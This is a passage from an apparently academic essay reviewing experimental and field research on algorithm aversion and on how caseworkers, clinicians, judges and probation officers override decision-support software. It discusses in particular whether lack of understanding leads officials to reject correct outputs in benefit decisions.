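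The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion don't make that comparison. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with about 2,400 people, some in a university laboratory and some online. In three studies, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done on their course. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. Before the forecasts that could earn them a bonus for accuracy, participants had to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own) would count.

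Some participants had already watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts and had seen the right answers. The model was better than the humans in every study. The humans' errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about the business students, and almost twice as large in forecasts about the airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Most of those who watched both the model and a human saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, even those who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

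This seems to happen because people forgive humans more readily than models. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it make fairly small mistakes, but seeing a human make larger mistakes barely changed their confidence in the human.

Differences in how well people understood the model do not explain these results. All participants in the admissions task read the same description of it as a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, and nobody saw the formula. The people who rejected it most often had seen it at work, so if anything they knew more about it than the others did. They had learned something about its error rate, which a caseworker ought to know, and this made them less willing to use it.

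It is also unclear how often this would happen in a benefits office. The participants learned the right answer seconds after each forecast, but caseworkers seldom learn it that quickly. They are more likely to lose confidence in a system after a newspaper story or a run of successful appeals.

The 2015 studies are about what happens after people see an algorithm err, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in a footnote to *Algorithm appreciation*, but readers have often taken them to mean that people dislike algorithms in general. In Logg and colleagues' own experiments, people who knew nothing about the quality of a prediction followed it more closely if they thought an algorithm had made it. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also bet on the model when they had no information about its performance. They couldn't see how the model worked either, so opacity alone did not make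 them reject it.

### Control without understanding

In a second set of experiments, people were more willing to use a model they knew to be imperfect if they could adjust its predictions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants could use a model's predictions or only their own, and they knew that the model was off by 17.5 points on average. The share who chose the model rose from 32 per cent when they had to use its predictions unchanged to 76 per cent when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points.

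The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 online workers, 47 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with about 70 per cent when they could, whether by up to 10, 5 or 2 points.

In the first study, people who could make adjustments used the model more than twice as often as people who couldn't, though they knew no more about how it worked. This suggests that another reason for some overrides may be that the caseworker wants a say in the decision. If she can only grant or refuse, she has no equivalent of a 2-point adjustment, and overriding is the only way she can affect the result.

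Dietvorst and colleagues also found that participants who were free to adjust the model made better forecasts. Sele and Chugunova, using much the same task, found that adjustments lowered accuracy. The two results are compatible because the studies compared adjustment with different alternatives. Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants would otherwise have ignored the model, and people forecast better with an adjusted model than with none. Sele and Chugunova compared people who could adjust an estimate with people who had to submit it unchanged. An agency whose staff must start from the system's output is closer to Sele and Chugunova's experiment.

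The participants, just over half of them students at ETH, knew that the model and the other people were equally accurate on average. Those who could not change the estimates still chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Those who could change them chose it 7 percentage points more often, and changed 63 per cent of the estimates they received. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 in the other group.

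They were also only slightly less likely to change estimates with large errors. They changed 60 per cent of the estimates that were off by 26 points or more and 64 per cent of those with smaller errors. When they did change an estimate, they moved it by an average of 9.6 points if its error was large and 11.3 points if it was small.

Participants were about equally likely to change an estimate whether it came from the model or from the other person. When they did change one, they changed the person's by slightly more. Neither source gave reasons, so people may adjust unexplained advice of any kind, but the experiment can't show whether reasons would have stopped them.

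### Clear and opaque models

Some experiments do vary what people understand. The most favourable to premise 3 is probably *Making sense of recommendations* (2019) by Michael Yeomans and colleagues, which compared a recommender system with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The system did better than even that person's friends and relatives, but participants still preferred to rely on humans, partly because they thought they understood better how a human would choose. Participants who read a fuller explanation of the system thought they understood it better and were more willing to use it.

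That is roughly what the premise predicts. However, the explanation covered only the system's general method, which the allowance caseworker may already have known, and not the reasons for any particular recommendation. Being willing to use a system is also different from keeping one of its outputs that looks wrong, and a bad joke recommendation, unlike a wrong allowance decision, doesn't deprive anyone of income.

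The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, are closer to the caseworker's position. Their 3,800 online workers estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and on ordinary apartments everybody saw the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model differed:

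| | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses two facts** | Clear and simple | Opaque, with few inputs |
| **Model uses eight facts** | Clear but complicated | Opaque, with many inputs |

The simple formula mostly added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it, and those who could see the simple formula guessed best. The researchers had therefore made some people understand the model better than others.

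Lack of understanding made no detectable difference to how closely participants followed a model's good predictions of apartment prices. For ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average by copying the model's price. They deviated from it, and those who could see the simple model's formula deviated about as far as those given an opaque model that used eight facts about each apartment. In the first experiment, participants said they were slightly more confident in the simple visible model (by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but they did not follow it more closely.

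The third experiment measured the influence of advice more directly. Participants estimated each price before they knew there would be a model, then saw its prediction and could revise their estimate. If $u_1$ is the first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate, the *weight of advice* is

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}.$$

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight didn't differ significantly between the simple visible model and the opaque model that used eight facts. It also didn't depend significantly on whether participants believed the opaque predictions came from a model or a human expert.

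Understanding the model had no visible effect even in the third experiment, where participants did not practise with the model first. In the first two experiments, participants practised on ten apartments and saw the model's prediction and the real price each time, so they might not have needed to understand the model because they had seen how accurate it was.

A better reply is that an average can hide opposite reactions. Some people may reject a prediction because they can't follow it, while others accept it because they feel unqualified to argue. If the two groups are about equally large, the average stays the same even though premise 3 is true of the first group. The experiments could also have missed a small effect, since the researchers chose the first one's sample size to detect differences of $50,000 or more. The results count against a large general tendency to reject what one doesn't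 understand, but they don't rule out that a particular caseworker did so.

To test how people responded to wrong predictions, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because of the extra bathrooms. Surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the value of a bathroom. The result was similar for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had a model estimated the apartment's price less accurately than people who had none, and people with a visible formula did worse than people with a hidden one.

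Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout. The visible formula was no longer a disadvantage in the third experiment, where participants had already looked at each apartment and made their own estimate. The fourth experiment tested the idea by warning some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw no warning again corrected the price less when the formula was visible. The warning made people correct the price more, and among those who saw it, the visible formula made no significant difference.

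Showing people a complicated formula may even have made them follow good predictions less closely. In the first two experiments, participants who could see how the model weighed all eight facts deviated more from its predictions for ordinary apartments than the other groups did. The researchers looked for this pattern only after they had the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons. The pattern should still worry an agency that intends to show its caseworkers two hundred contributions to a score.

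### Explanations of right and wrong advice

An explanation helps review if it makes people keep more correct outputs without making them miss more errors. To test this, researchers have to report results for correct and wrong advice separately. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) does so for 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose antidepressants for 17 invented patients, based on short descriptions. Five descriptions came without advice. The other 12 came with a recommended drug, presented as coming from a machine-learning model. The recommended drug was a good choice in eight cases and a poor one in four.

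Five experts had rated the possible drugs, and clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a bad one. They averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with recommendations, whereas always taking the recommended drug would have scored 0.667. On balance, the clinicians gained nothing from advice that was much better than their own judgement.

The clinicians must have rejected most of the correct recommendations. Accepting one scored 1, and the average score on those cases was 0.384, so they accepted at most about 38 per cent. A rejection was not necessarily harmful, because the clinician could have picked another drug that the experts also liked. But the low average means that many of the drugs they picked instead were worse.

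The researchers also varied the explanation for each recommendation. Some recommendations had none, and some had only an empty one, a statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Other explanations listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

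| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The analysis found no significant effect of explanations when the advice was correct, and the scores in the middle column are not clearly higher in the last two rows than in the first. They should be if the clinicians had rejected correct advice because they didn't know the reasons for it.

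When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored lowest with the explanation that listed four facts about the patient, which is the type the Norwegian sick-leave tool would have given its advisers. They scored significantly lower than they did without any advice, but the study doesn't establish that they scored lower than with the same wrong advice and no explanation. The explanation itself may therefore not have caused the extra mistakes. With wrong advice, clinicians scored highest when they saw the prescribing rules, perhaps because a clinician can check a rule about insomnia against what she knows of the patient, but that difference could be due to chance.

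The clinicians had some reason to be sceptical. A third of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers labelled each one as coming from a different model so that the clinicians could not judge how accurate the advice was overall. A caseworker who uses the same well-tested system every day has better grounds for trusting it.

Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who weren't familiar with it at all. More familiar clinicians also scored lower and were more confident. The researchers didn't assign familiarity at random, so it may not have caused these differences. Still, one would expect the opposite pattern if ignorance of machine learning were the main reason for rejecting its advice.

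### Professionals who saw the reasons

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they had chosen had done.

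About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from either a "generic" AI system, which took gender and nationality into account, or a "fair" one, which did not. Both systems explained their grades by putting plus or minus signs next to each of an applicant's characteristics to show its effect on the overall grade. A professional could see, for example, that an applicant's income had raised his grade and his interview had lowered it.

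The professionals made little use of the grades. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those who had an AI earned no more than those who decided alone.

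So people with relevant jobs rejected much useful advice even though the reasons for it were on the screen. The experiment can't show whether the reasons helped, because every participant who had an AI saw them. Perhaps the professionals would have followed unexplained grades even less. But at least some of the rejections must have had a cause other than missing reasons.

One likely cause is that people had their own views about whom to choose. Before the experiment, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences influenced their choices as strongly with an AI as without one. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they could judge individual cases better than an AI and doubted that it could assess something like an interview. They also asked for more guidance on when to override it.

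Gaudeul and colleagues call the professionals' behaviour algorithm aversion. Strictly, that term means the professionals would have accepted the same advice from a human, but no group received human advice. They may instead have given too little weight to anyone's opinion but their own.

The grades affected which mistakes people made. Professionals who decided alone favoured women somewhat. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women, and with the fair AI the gender difference disappeared. They were equally likely to follow either system, even though the researchers had told them which one could lead them to discriminate. So the reasons on the screen didn't make them selective in the way human oversight requires. The published results don't separate grades that picked the better performer from grades that didn't, so they don't give a detection rate or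 a wrongful-override rate.

### From laboratory subjects to caseworkers

Students and online workers are suitable subjects for some parts of this question. If failing to understand an output usually made people reject it, the effect should appear in people without professional training. Researchers can also choose at random who gets an explanation and check answers against known facts, such as recorded apartment prices. An agency that studies its own caseworkers can rarely do either.

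These experiments don't show how often caseworkers reject correct outputs. The online workers who priced apartments were paid the same whatever they answered, while a caseworker may have to defend her decision to a supervisor or a court. She also knows more about her subject, which could make her more likely to reject a correct output. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 experiment in which people with more expertise relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. Sele and Chugunova think that experts might have relied on the advice less than their own participants did. But a caseworker may be able to telephone the applicant and learn something useful, which nobody in these experiments could do.

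The laboratory model was also only mildly opaque. A person who sees eight facts about an apartment and a predicted price can make a fair guess at why the price is high, even if the formula is hidden. The allowance caseworker faced two hundred data points whose effects depended on one another. Sele and Chugunova warn that reviewers of such a system may have to judge it on less information than it used, or may be overwhelmed if they see everything. Lack of understanding may lead people to reject outputs only when it is as complete as hers was.

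Benefit decisions also differ from price estimates because the caseworker must either grant or refuse. Suppose she would have put the man's chance of working again at 20 per cent, the system's estimate is 70, and the law requires at least 50. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.5, she ends up at 45 per cent and refuses. Researchers studying price estimates would count this as moving halfway towards good advice, but in the benefits office she has overridden a correct output. A weight of 0.6 would have brought her to 50 per cent and a grant. Even a small effect of explanations on people's estimates could therefore prevent some wrong refusals.

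The results may also depend on the kind of explanation. Participants in these experiments saw plus signs, formulas or a few highlighted facts, so the results may not apply to a page of prose from a language model.

But the biggest gap is in the researchers' choice of cases. In the apartment experiments, the good predictions were for ordinary apartments and the bad ones for strange apartments, whereas the allowance combines a correct output with a file that makes it look wrong. On an ordinary case, someone may not care how the model works because its answer seems reasonable. An explanation is much more useful to her when a sound recommendation surprises her, and that is when premise 3 is most likely to be true.

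An experiment could test this with old files for which a panel of experts has settled the right decision. The researchers would pick out recommendations that caseworkers find surprising, some correct and some wrong, and give reasons for them to a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers. If premise 3 is right, the caseworkers given reasons will accept more of the correct recommendations. If they also accept more of the wrong ones, the reasons have mainly made them more willing to go along with the system. To separate understanding from persuasion, a third group could get explanations that sound equally good but have nothing to do with how the system reached its result.

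## What caseworkers do with deployed systems

Researchers who study working offices mostly count how often officials depart from the software's output, because these offices don't give an explanation to half of their caseworkers and withhold it from the rest. Sometimes researchers can also estimate whether the departures helped. Both measures matter for the rehabilitation allowance. Premise 3 requires that officials override the output because they can't follow it, and premise 4 requires that people end up worse off as a result.

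### A Swiss tool that caseworkers could leave closed

In 2005, the Swiss government tested software that advised caseworkers on courses and work programmes for unemployed people. For each jobseeker, it predicted the number of months of stable employment in the coming year if they started each type of programme now, and if they started none. One person's predictions ranged from 6.7 months with no programme to 2.7 with a job-search course, with a computer course at 6.1. The screen showed the best options in green and the worst in red, and the caseworker could choose any of them.

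*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes the trial, which took place in 21 offices. A random half of the regular caseworkers could see the software's predictions. Outside Geneva, they chose the top-rated option for 12 per cent of their jobseekers. The researchers also ran the software for the other caseworkers' jobseekers without showing anyone the results, and those caseworkers had chosen the top-rated option 12 per cent of the time too. When the researchers counted any option in the software's best group as agreement, the rate was 29 per cent in both groups. So the caseworkers with access seem to have made the choices they would have made anyway, rather than overriding the software in 88 per cent of cases.

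*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2007, working-paper version) reports that many caseworkers hardly looked at the predictions available to them, and that overall they opened them for 37 per cent of jobseekers. Of the 142 caseworkers with access, 21 never opened any, and those in Geneva opened them for fewer than 1 per cent of their clients on average. The most active caseworker opened them for 83 per cent. The 21 who never opened a prediction can't have rejected one because they didn't understand its basis.

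The predictions that caseworkers did open had no consistent effect on their choices either. The one clear exception was among newly registered jobseekers in Basel, where caseworkers agreed with the software less often when they opened its predictions. This difference disappeared when the researchers took the jobseekers' characteristics into account.

Behncke and colleagues suggest two explanations. Caseworkers may have trusted their own experience more than any statistics, or they may have feared losing their discretion if the trial succeeded. The trial didn't measure either of these, or whether caseworkers understood the predictions after their one-hour introduction.

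Caseworkers may also have had goals for their clients other than the outcome the software measured, which was months of stable employment within a year. In a survey, about 40 per cent of Swiss caseworkers said that their main goal with low-skilled jobseekers was to improve the client's personal situation. Only about 25 per cent named a quick return to work, which Swiss law emphasises. A caseworker could understand that a job-search course was predicted to lead to only 2.7 months of stable employment and still choose it because her client had lost all confidence.

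The trial also does not show whether the caseworkers were wrong to ignore the software. Earlier research had found that caseworkers matched people to programmes no better than chance, so there was reason to hope the software would do better. But access to it changed hardly any of their choices, so the researchers had no difference in employment by which to judge its advice. They suggest paying caseworkers to follow the software's advice during a pilot, so that an agency can find out whether its system works.

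### Sweden's overrides and their results

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service made in 2022. The service's algorithm uses 26 items, including a jobseeker's age, education, past unemployment and postcode area, to predict whether they will find work within six months. It recommends that people with good prospects search for work on their own and that the others join a programme. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it.

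On average, caseworkers departed from 13.5 per cent of recommendations: 9.3 per cent of those to search for work alone, and 54 per cent of those to join a programme. The 54 per cent figure may be too high. The records have no field for the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer inferred it partly from whether the person started a programme within three months. The case of someone who found a job before the programme began could therefore count as an override.

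Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting and get whichever caseworker the service assigns to that slot. Caseworkers who often override the system therefore see a similar mix of people to those who rarely do, so a difference in how their jobseekers fare probably comes from the caseworkers' decisions. This assignment also helps with the problem of selective labels, which here means that nobody sees how people in a programme would have done without it.

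To estimate this, Rambjer used a method from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's work on bail. She took all jobseekers who scored above some cut-off and calculated the share that each caseworker left to search alone. She plotted this share against the employment rate of the people left alone, and extended the line to an imaginary caseworker who leaves everyone alone. The employment rate at that point estimates how everyone above the cut-off would have done without a programme, and so what the algorithm would have achieved by leaving exactly those people alone.

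Among the people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had picked the same number. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers beat the algorithm by this measure. About 71 per cent did better than random selection, so most had some skill at judging people's prospects, but they either judged less accurately than the algorithm or gave less weight to those prospects when choosing.

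Overrides also seem to have lowered employment overall. Rambjer compared jobseekers whose caseworkers often overrode the system with those whose caseworkers rarely did. She estimates that moving from no overrides to the average rate reduced the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After a year, the estimated loss was smaller and statistically uncertain, though cumulative earnings were still about 3 per cent lower. People on a course have less time to look for work, but Rambjer attributes most of the loss to which people caseworkers sent on courses, rather than how many.

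This supports premise 4 as a claim about averages. It is surprising because the software was not very good. According to the employment service, it classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. It also relied so heavily on postcode data that it distinguished poorly between people from the same area. The service replaced it in April 2023. If a system is wrong in about 32 per cent of cases, reviewers break even when they are slightly more than twice as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. Although the Swedish caseworkers could talk to each jobseeker, their overrides did some harm on average.

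It is less clear that each override replaced a correct decision. The service wants both to help the people with the worst prospects and to get as many people as possible into work. These aims conflict if a course helps someone with middling prospects much more than someone with very poor ones. The algorithm predicts only who will struggle, so a caseworker might override it to send the person who would gain more. Rambjer thinks caseworkers may be attempting this and misjudging who benefits, since employment fell. But she could follow most people for no more than a year, and training may take longer to raise employment.

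### What the Swedish caseworkers wrote down

Swedish caseworkers had to give a reason when they departed from a recommendation for coaching or other help with job search. Rambjer read the reasons and compared outcomes for jobseekers whom caseworkers had let search alone. The benchmark is 55.6 per cent, the share of jobseekers who would have found full-time work within six months if caseworkers had chosen at random whom to let search alone.

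| Recorded reason | Employment rate compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| He already has some work or will soon start a job | 23.5 points higher |
| He has good prospects of finding work | 6.8 points higher |
| Another organisation is already helping him | 16.5 points lower |
| He sits on a company's board, so he isn't eligible | 17.5 points lower |
| He declined the programme | 32.0 points lower |

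The most common reason was that the jobseeker already had some work or was about to start a job. That is close to a broken-leg case, because a signed contract matters more than a forecast based on someone's postcode. Caseworkers who wrote that a jobseeker had good prospects were disagreeing with the forecast, and on average their disagreement seems to have had some basis. The company rule has nothing to do with forecasts. The people who declined the programme did very badly on their own, which suggests that caseworkers should have insisted, at least if the programme would have helped.

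An override rate adds all of these together. Rambjer does not list failure to understand the recommendation as a reason, but few officials would enter that in a file. They might write "good prospects" when their real reason was that the recommendation made no sense to them. Her data can't settle whether this happened, because every caseworker saw only the recommendation and there was no comparison group that knew the reasons behind it.

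The caseworkers who outperformed the algorithm were no more experienced or better paid than the others, but they overrode it less often. This fits the advice Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave clinicians in 1989, though it doesn't prove that the other caseworkers would improve by overriding less.

The overrides also changed who got help. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than Rambjer thinks their prospects justified. Caseworkers sent 15.3 per cent of immigrants and 12.7 per cent of Swedish-born people, narrowing the gap mainly by sending more of the Swedish-born. The overrides lowered employment among the Swedish-born and had no detectable effect on employment among immigrants.

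### Caseworkers who believed the prediction

A field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg comes closer to showing whether officials take in a forecast they can't retrace. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analyse 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. After the first meeting, software predicted how long each would stay unemployed, using about 250 variables that included the caseworker's own ratings of things like motivation and application quality. After giving their own estimates, the 86 caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their clients, on a display like a barometer.

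The caseworkers changed their estimates in response to the predictions, even though nobody can work out from a barometer how 250 variables produce a forecast of five months. This counts against the idea that opacity by itself makes officials dismiss an output. But a caseworker risks little by accepting that someone will probably need five months to find a job, whereas the allowance caseworker had to sign a grant that looked wrong to her. The Fribourg staff had also supplied some of the data themselves, which may have made the forecasts easier to accept.

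The canton wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long unemployment and support them early. Instead, caseworkers put more effort into people predicted to have short spells of unemployment. These people were more likely to get a second meeting within a month, and they left unemployment sooner. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell.

When caseworkers saw no prediction, they didn't put more effort into people whom they expected to find work quickly, which suggests that they don't simply prefer easy cases that make their results look good. Arni and Körtner think the prediction changed what a supervisor could blame caseworkers for. If someone with poor prospects is still unemployed after a year, the caseworker can point to the forecast. If the software predicted that a man would find work within three months and he is still looking after six, she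 seems to have done something wrong. Supervisors in the Swiss system do monitor such results and discuss them with staff. The explanation fits the findings, but the researchers developed it to make sense of them, and the experiment didn't vary what supervisors could see.

The software in Fribourg gave caseworkers forecasts but recommended no action, so they had nothing to override. The extra help still went to different people than the canton intended, which an agency that monitored only overrides would have missed.

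### Poland's missing overrides

Polish advisers almost never changed the software's result. The override rate usually quoted for the three-category profiling system of 2014 to 2019 is 0.58 per cent. This figure probably comes from the Polish labour ministry, which wrote a report on why advisers had changed people's categories in 2014 and later wrote three evaluations of the profiling data. The rate can include only changes that advisers entered in the system.

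It is hard to believe that the rate was so low because the categories were nearly always right. *Are the Algorithms Misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) analysed the scoring formula and found it methodologically unsound. If one category in ten was wrong, the advisers would have caught at most 5.8 per cent of the errors, even if every recorded override had corrected one. If every override had been wrongful, they would have overturned only about 0.6 per cent of the correct categories. By the official count, then, advisers in Poland can't have made many wrongful overrides and very probably missed many errors.

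In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics, and found that the advisers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it. They attribute this reluctance to policy and to how the offices worked. For example, managers discouraged overrides, and an adviser who changed a category left an electronic trace.

Advisers also worked around the system without openly correcting it. The software calculated the category from points given for each answer to a questionnaire. An adviser who thought a woman belonged in another category could, for instance, ask her the questions in a way that led to that category. The record would then show that the adviser had agreed with the computer. The true rate of disagreement must have been higher than 0.58 per cent, but the official statistics don't show how much higher.

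The Polish case raises another problem for premise 3. A questionnaire with points is simple compared with the system in the allowance example, and anyone who has the points can add them up. The advisers mostly objected to a result they thought unsuitable. If some of them also didn't understand it, that led to very few open overrides.

### Call workers and child protection

Call workers in Allegheny County contradicted the software, and often when they should have. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared risk scores that a technical fault had distorted with the scores the software should have shown. The call workers were less likely to follow the distorted scores, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them.

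They managed this without being able to retrace the calculation, probably because the score didn't fit what the caller had told them. Their case suggests that a reviewer needs information that bears on the same question as the output, but may not need to know how the software produced that output.

But a "wrong" score here is one that the software miscalculated. A score can be calculated correctly and still be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger, or be miscalculated and happen to point to the right decision. So we can learn from the comparison that call workers reacted to bad data, but not how many families would have been better off if the workers had followed every correctly calculated score.

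*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) offers more support for premise 3. In fieldwork at an American child welfare agency, Devansh Saxena and colleagues found that caseworkers distrusted tools that nobody had properly explained to them, as one would expect if people reject what they don't understand. Such fieldwork is good at showing how officials feel about a tool and why, but it can't show how often they rejected a correct output or whether a better explanation would have prevented it. Some of the distrust may also have been justified, since an agency that explains its tools badly may have chosen unsuitable ones.

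Risk scores sometimes improve such work. Rambjer mentions a study by Grimon and Mills in social services, where people and an algorithm together achieved better outcomes. The obstacles that keep officials in one office from using good advice evidently don't stop officials everywhere.

### Judges and probation officers

The most precise measurements of whether overrides help come from courts. Angelova and colleagues found that nine in ten bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They also report what they call suggestive evidence that the other judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less strongly to striking events.

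All the judges used the same algorithm, so its opacity alone can't explain why some overrode it well and others badly. Pretrial risk scores are also often quite easy to follow, as many simply add up points for age, past convictions and missed court dates. A judge who detains a defendant despite a low score because the alleged offence was shocking probably understands the score but thinks it leaves out something important. This judge's situation is closer to the case of Molly and the child who had died than to that of the allowance caseworker.

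Probation officers can also change the risk level that a tool assigns. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, found that such changes made the American federal tool's predictions less accurate. Officers nearly always moved people to a higher level, especially those convicted of sexual offences. One likely reason is that an officer who lowers someone's risk level will have a lot to explain if that person reoffends, while hardly anyone will complain about a needless increase.

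Comparing risk levels with later arrests is an imperfect way to judge an officer's decision, because a higher risk level usually brings closer supervision. That supervision may prevent some offences, which makes the decision to assign a higher level look like a false alarm, or it may detect more offences, which makes the decision look better than it was. Researchers can't easily remove either effect.

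### Why override rates differ so much

Officials in the employment services departed from the software's output at some of the highest and lowest rates reported. The services also differed in what an official had to do to depart from it.

| Service | Departures from the output | What a departure required |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2005 | 88 per cent of choices, with or without access | Nothing, since the caseworker chose the programme anyway |
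| Sweden, 2022 | 13.5 per cent | A written reason or a committee's approval for some changes, nothing for others |
| Poland, 2014 to 2019 | 0.58 per cent, as reported | A recorded change that managers discouraged |

In both Switzerland and Poland, the most common behaviour was also the one that took the least effort. Swiss caseworkers could carry on as before, and had to log in and read a screen to learn what the software advised. In Poland, the computer's category stood unless an adviser changed it. Three services are too few to prove that effort explains the difference, since the software, the law and the decisions also differed. But effort would explain how sceptical officials could ignore a system in one country and nearly always accept its results in another.

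Concern about blame may have the same effect. Albright (2023), cited by Arni and Körtner, reports that judges follow recommendations partly because doing so shields them if a defendant reoffends. In Fribourg, the software only predicted how long someone would be unemployed, and the prediction gave supervisors a standard to hold caseworkers to. Officials may therefore feel safer when software gives advice and more exposed when it gives a forecast.

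Officials who expect to lose their jobs or their discretion to a system have another reason to avoid it. Canada developed a system of this kind in the 1990s but never introduced it. Behncke and colleagues attribute this mainly to worries about data security and to resistance from frontline staff, who saw the system as a threat to their jobs. Better explanations of its forecasts would not have removed that threat.

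An override rate is therefore better evidence of how an office has arranged its work than of whether its staff understand the software. If the agency in the allowance example found that its caseworkers overrode 20 per cent of recommendations, it should first ask what happens to a caseworker who signs a grant that later looks foolish.

### Causes that these studies can't separate

None of these studies tests whether caseworkers who didn't understand a correct output were more likely to reject it than caseworkers who did. So even when researchers find many harmful overrides, as in Sweden, they may still not know whether incomprehension caused any of them.

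When a caseworker departs from the software's recommendation, the records show the recommendation and the decision but not the reason. For example, a Swedish caseworker might send a woman to a training course although the software recommended that she look for work on her own. The caseworker may not have understood why the software was so optimistic about the woman's prospects, or may have learned in the meeting that the woman's qualifications were out of date. The caseworker may also have been under pressure to fill places on the course, or so short of time that she relied on a rule of thumb.

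The effect of workload is especially hard to isolate. In the 2005 Swiss trial, some caseworkers had 10 or 20 clients at a time and others had about 150. A caseworker with 150 clients may not open a prediction because she has no time to read it. But a heavy caseload could also push her to accept whatever the screen shows, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska count working conditions among the things that shaped the Polish advisers' behaviour. Whether she ignores or accepts the output probably depends on which is quicker.

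A caseworker's private knowledge can justify an override that looks wrong. If the woman's qualifications really were out of date, the caseworker was right to send her on a course, even if people in her position usually find work on their own. Rambjer's method allows for private knowledge because it compares results without assuming how caseworkers reached their decisions. It shows that on average their knowledge didn't make up for their mistakes, but it can't identify the cases in which it did.

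The causes can also act together. The allowance caseworker couldn't explain the recommendation, and she feared an auditor's questions about a weak file. She might have signed it anyway without that fear, or despite the fear if she had seen a good reason for the grant. If both are true, removing either cause would have saved the correct decision, so it makes little sense to call only one of them the real cause.

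The Fribourg experiment varied whether a caseworker saw a prediction but not whether she knew the reasons for it, so it did not isolate the effect of understanding. Its design could have helped to do so, because each caseworker had clients with and without a prediction, and her workload, supervisor and attitude to computers were the same for both groups.

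## When a correct decision may properly be set aside for lack of reasons

Suppose premise 3 is true of the allowance caseworker, and she refused the grant because she couldn't follow the recommendation. She could still argue that officials must be able to justify their decisions, so she was bound not to sign a grant she couldn't justify, even if it was right. If this defence works, some wrongful overrides are not the caseworker's mistake, and the agency is to blame for giving her a system that provides no reasons.

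### What the duty to give reasons is for

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to good administration. This includes a right to be heard before an authority takes an adverse measure against them, and it obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. The article binds only the EU's institutions. When national authorities apply EU law, a general principle of EU law requires them to give reasons. Otherwise, their duty to give reasons comes from their own country's law, which governs most benefit claims.

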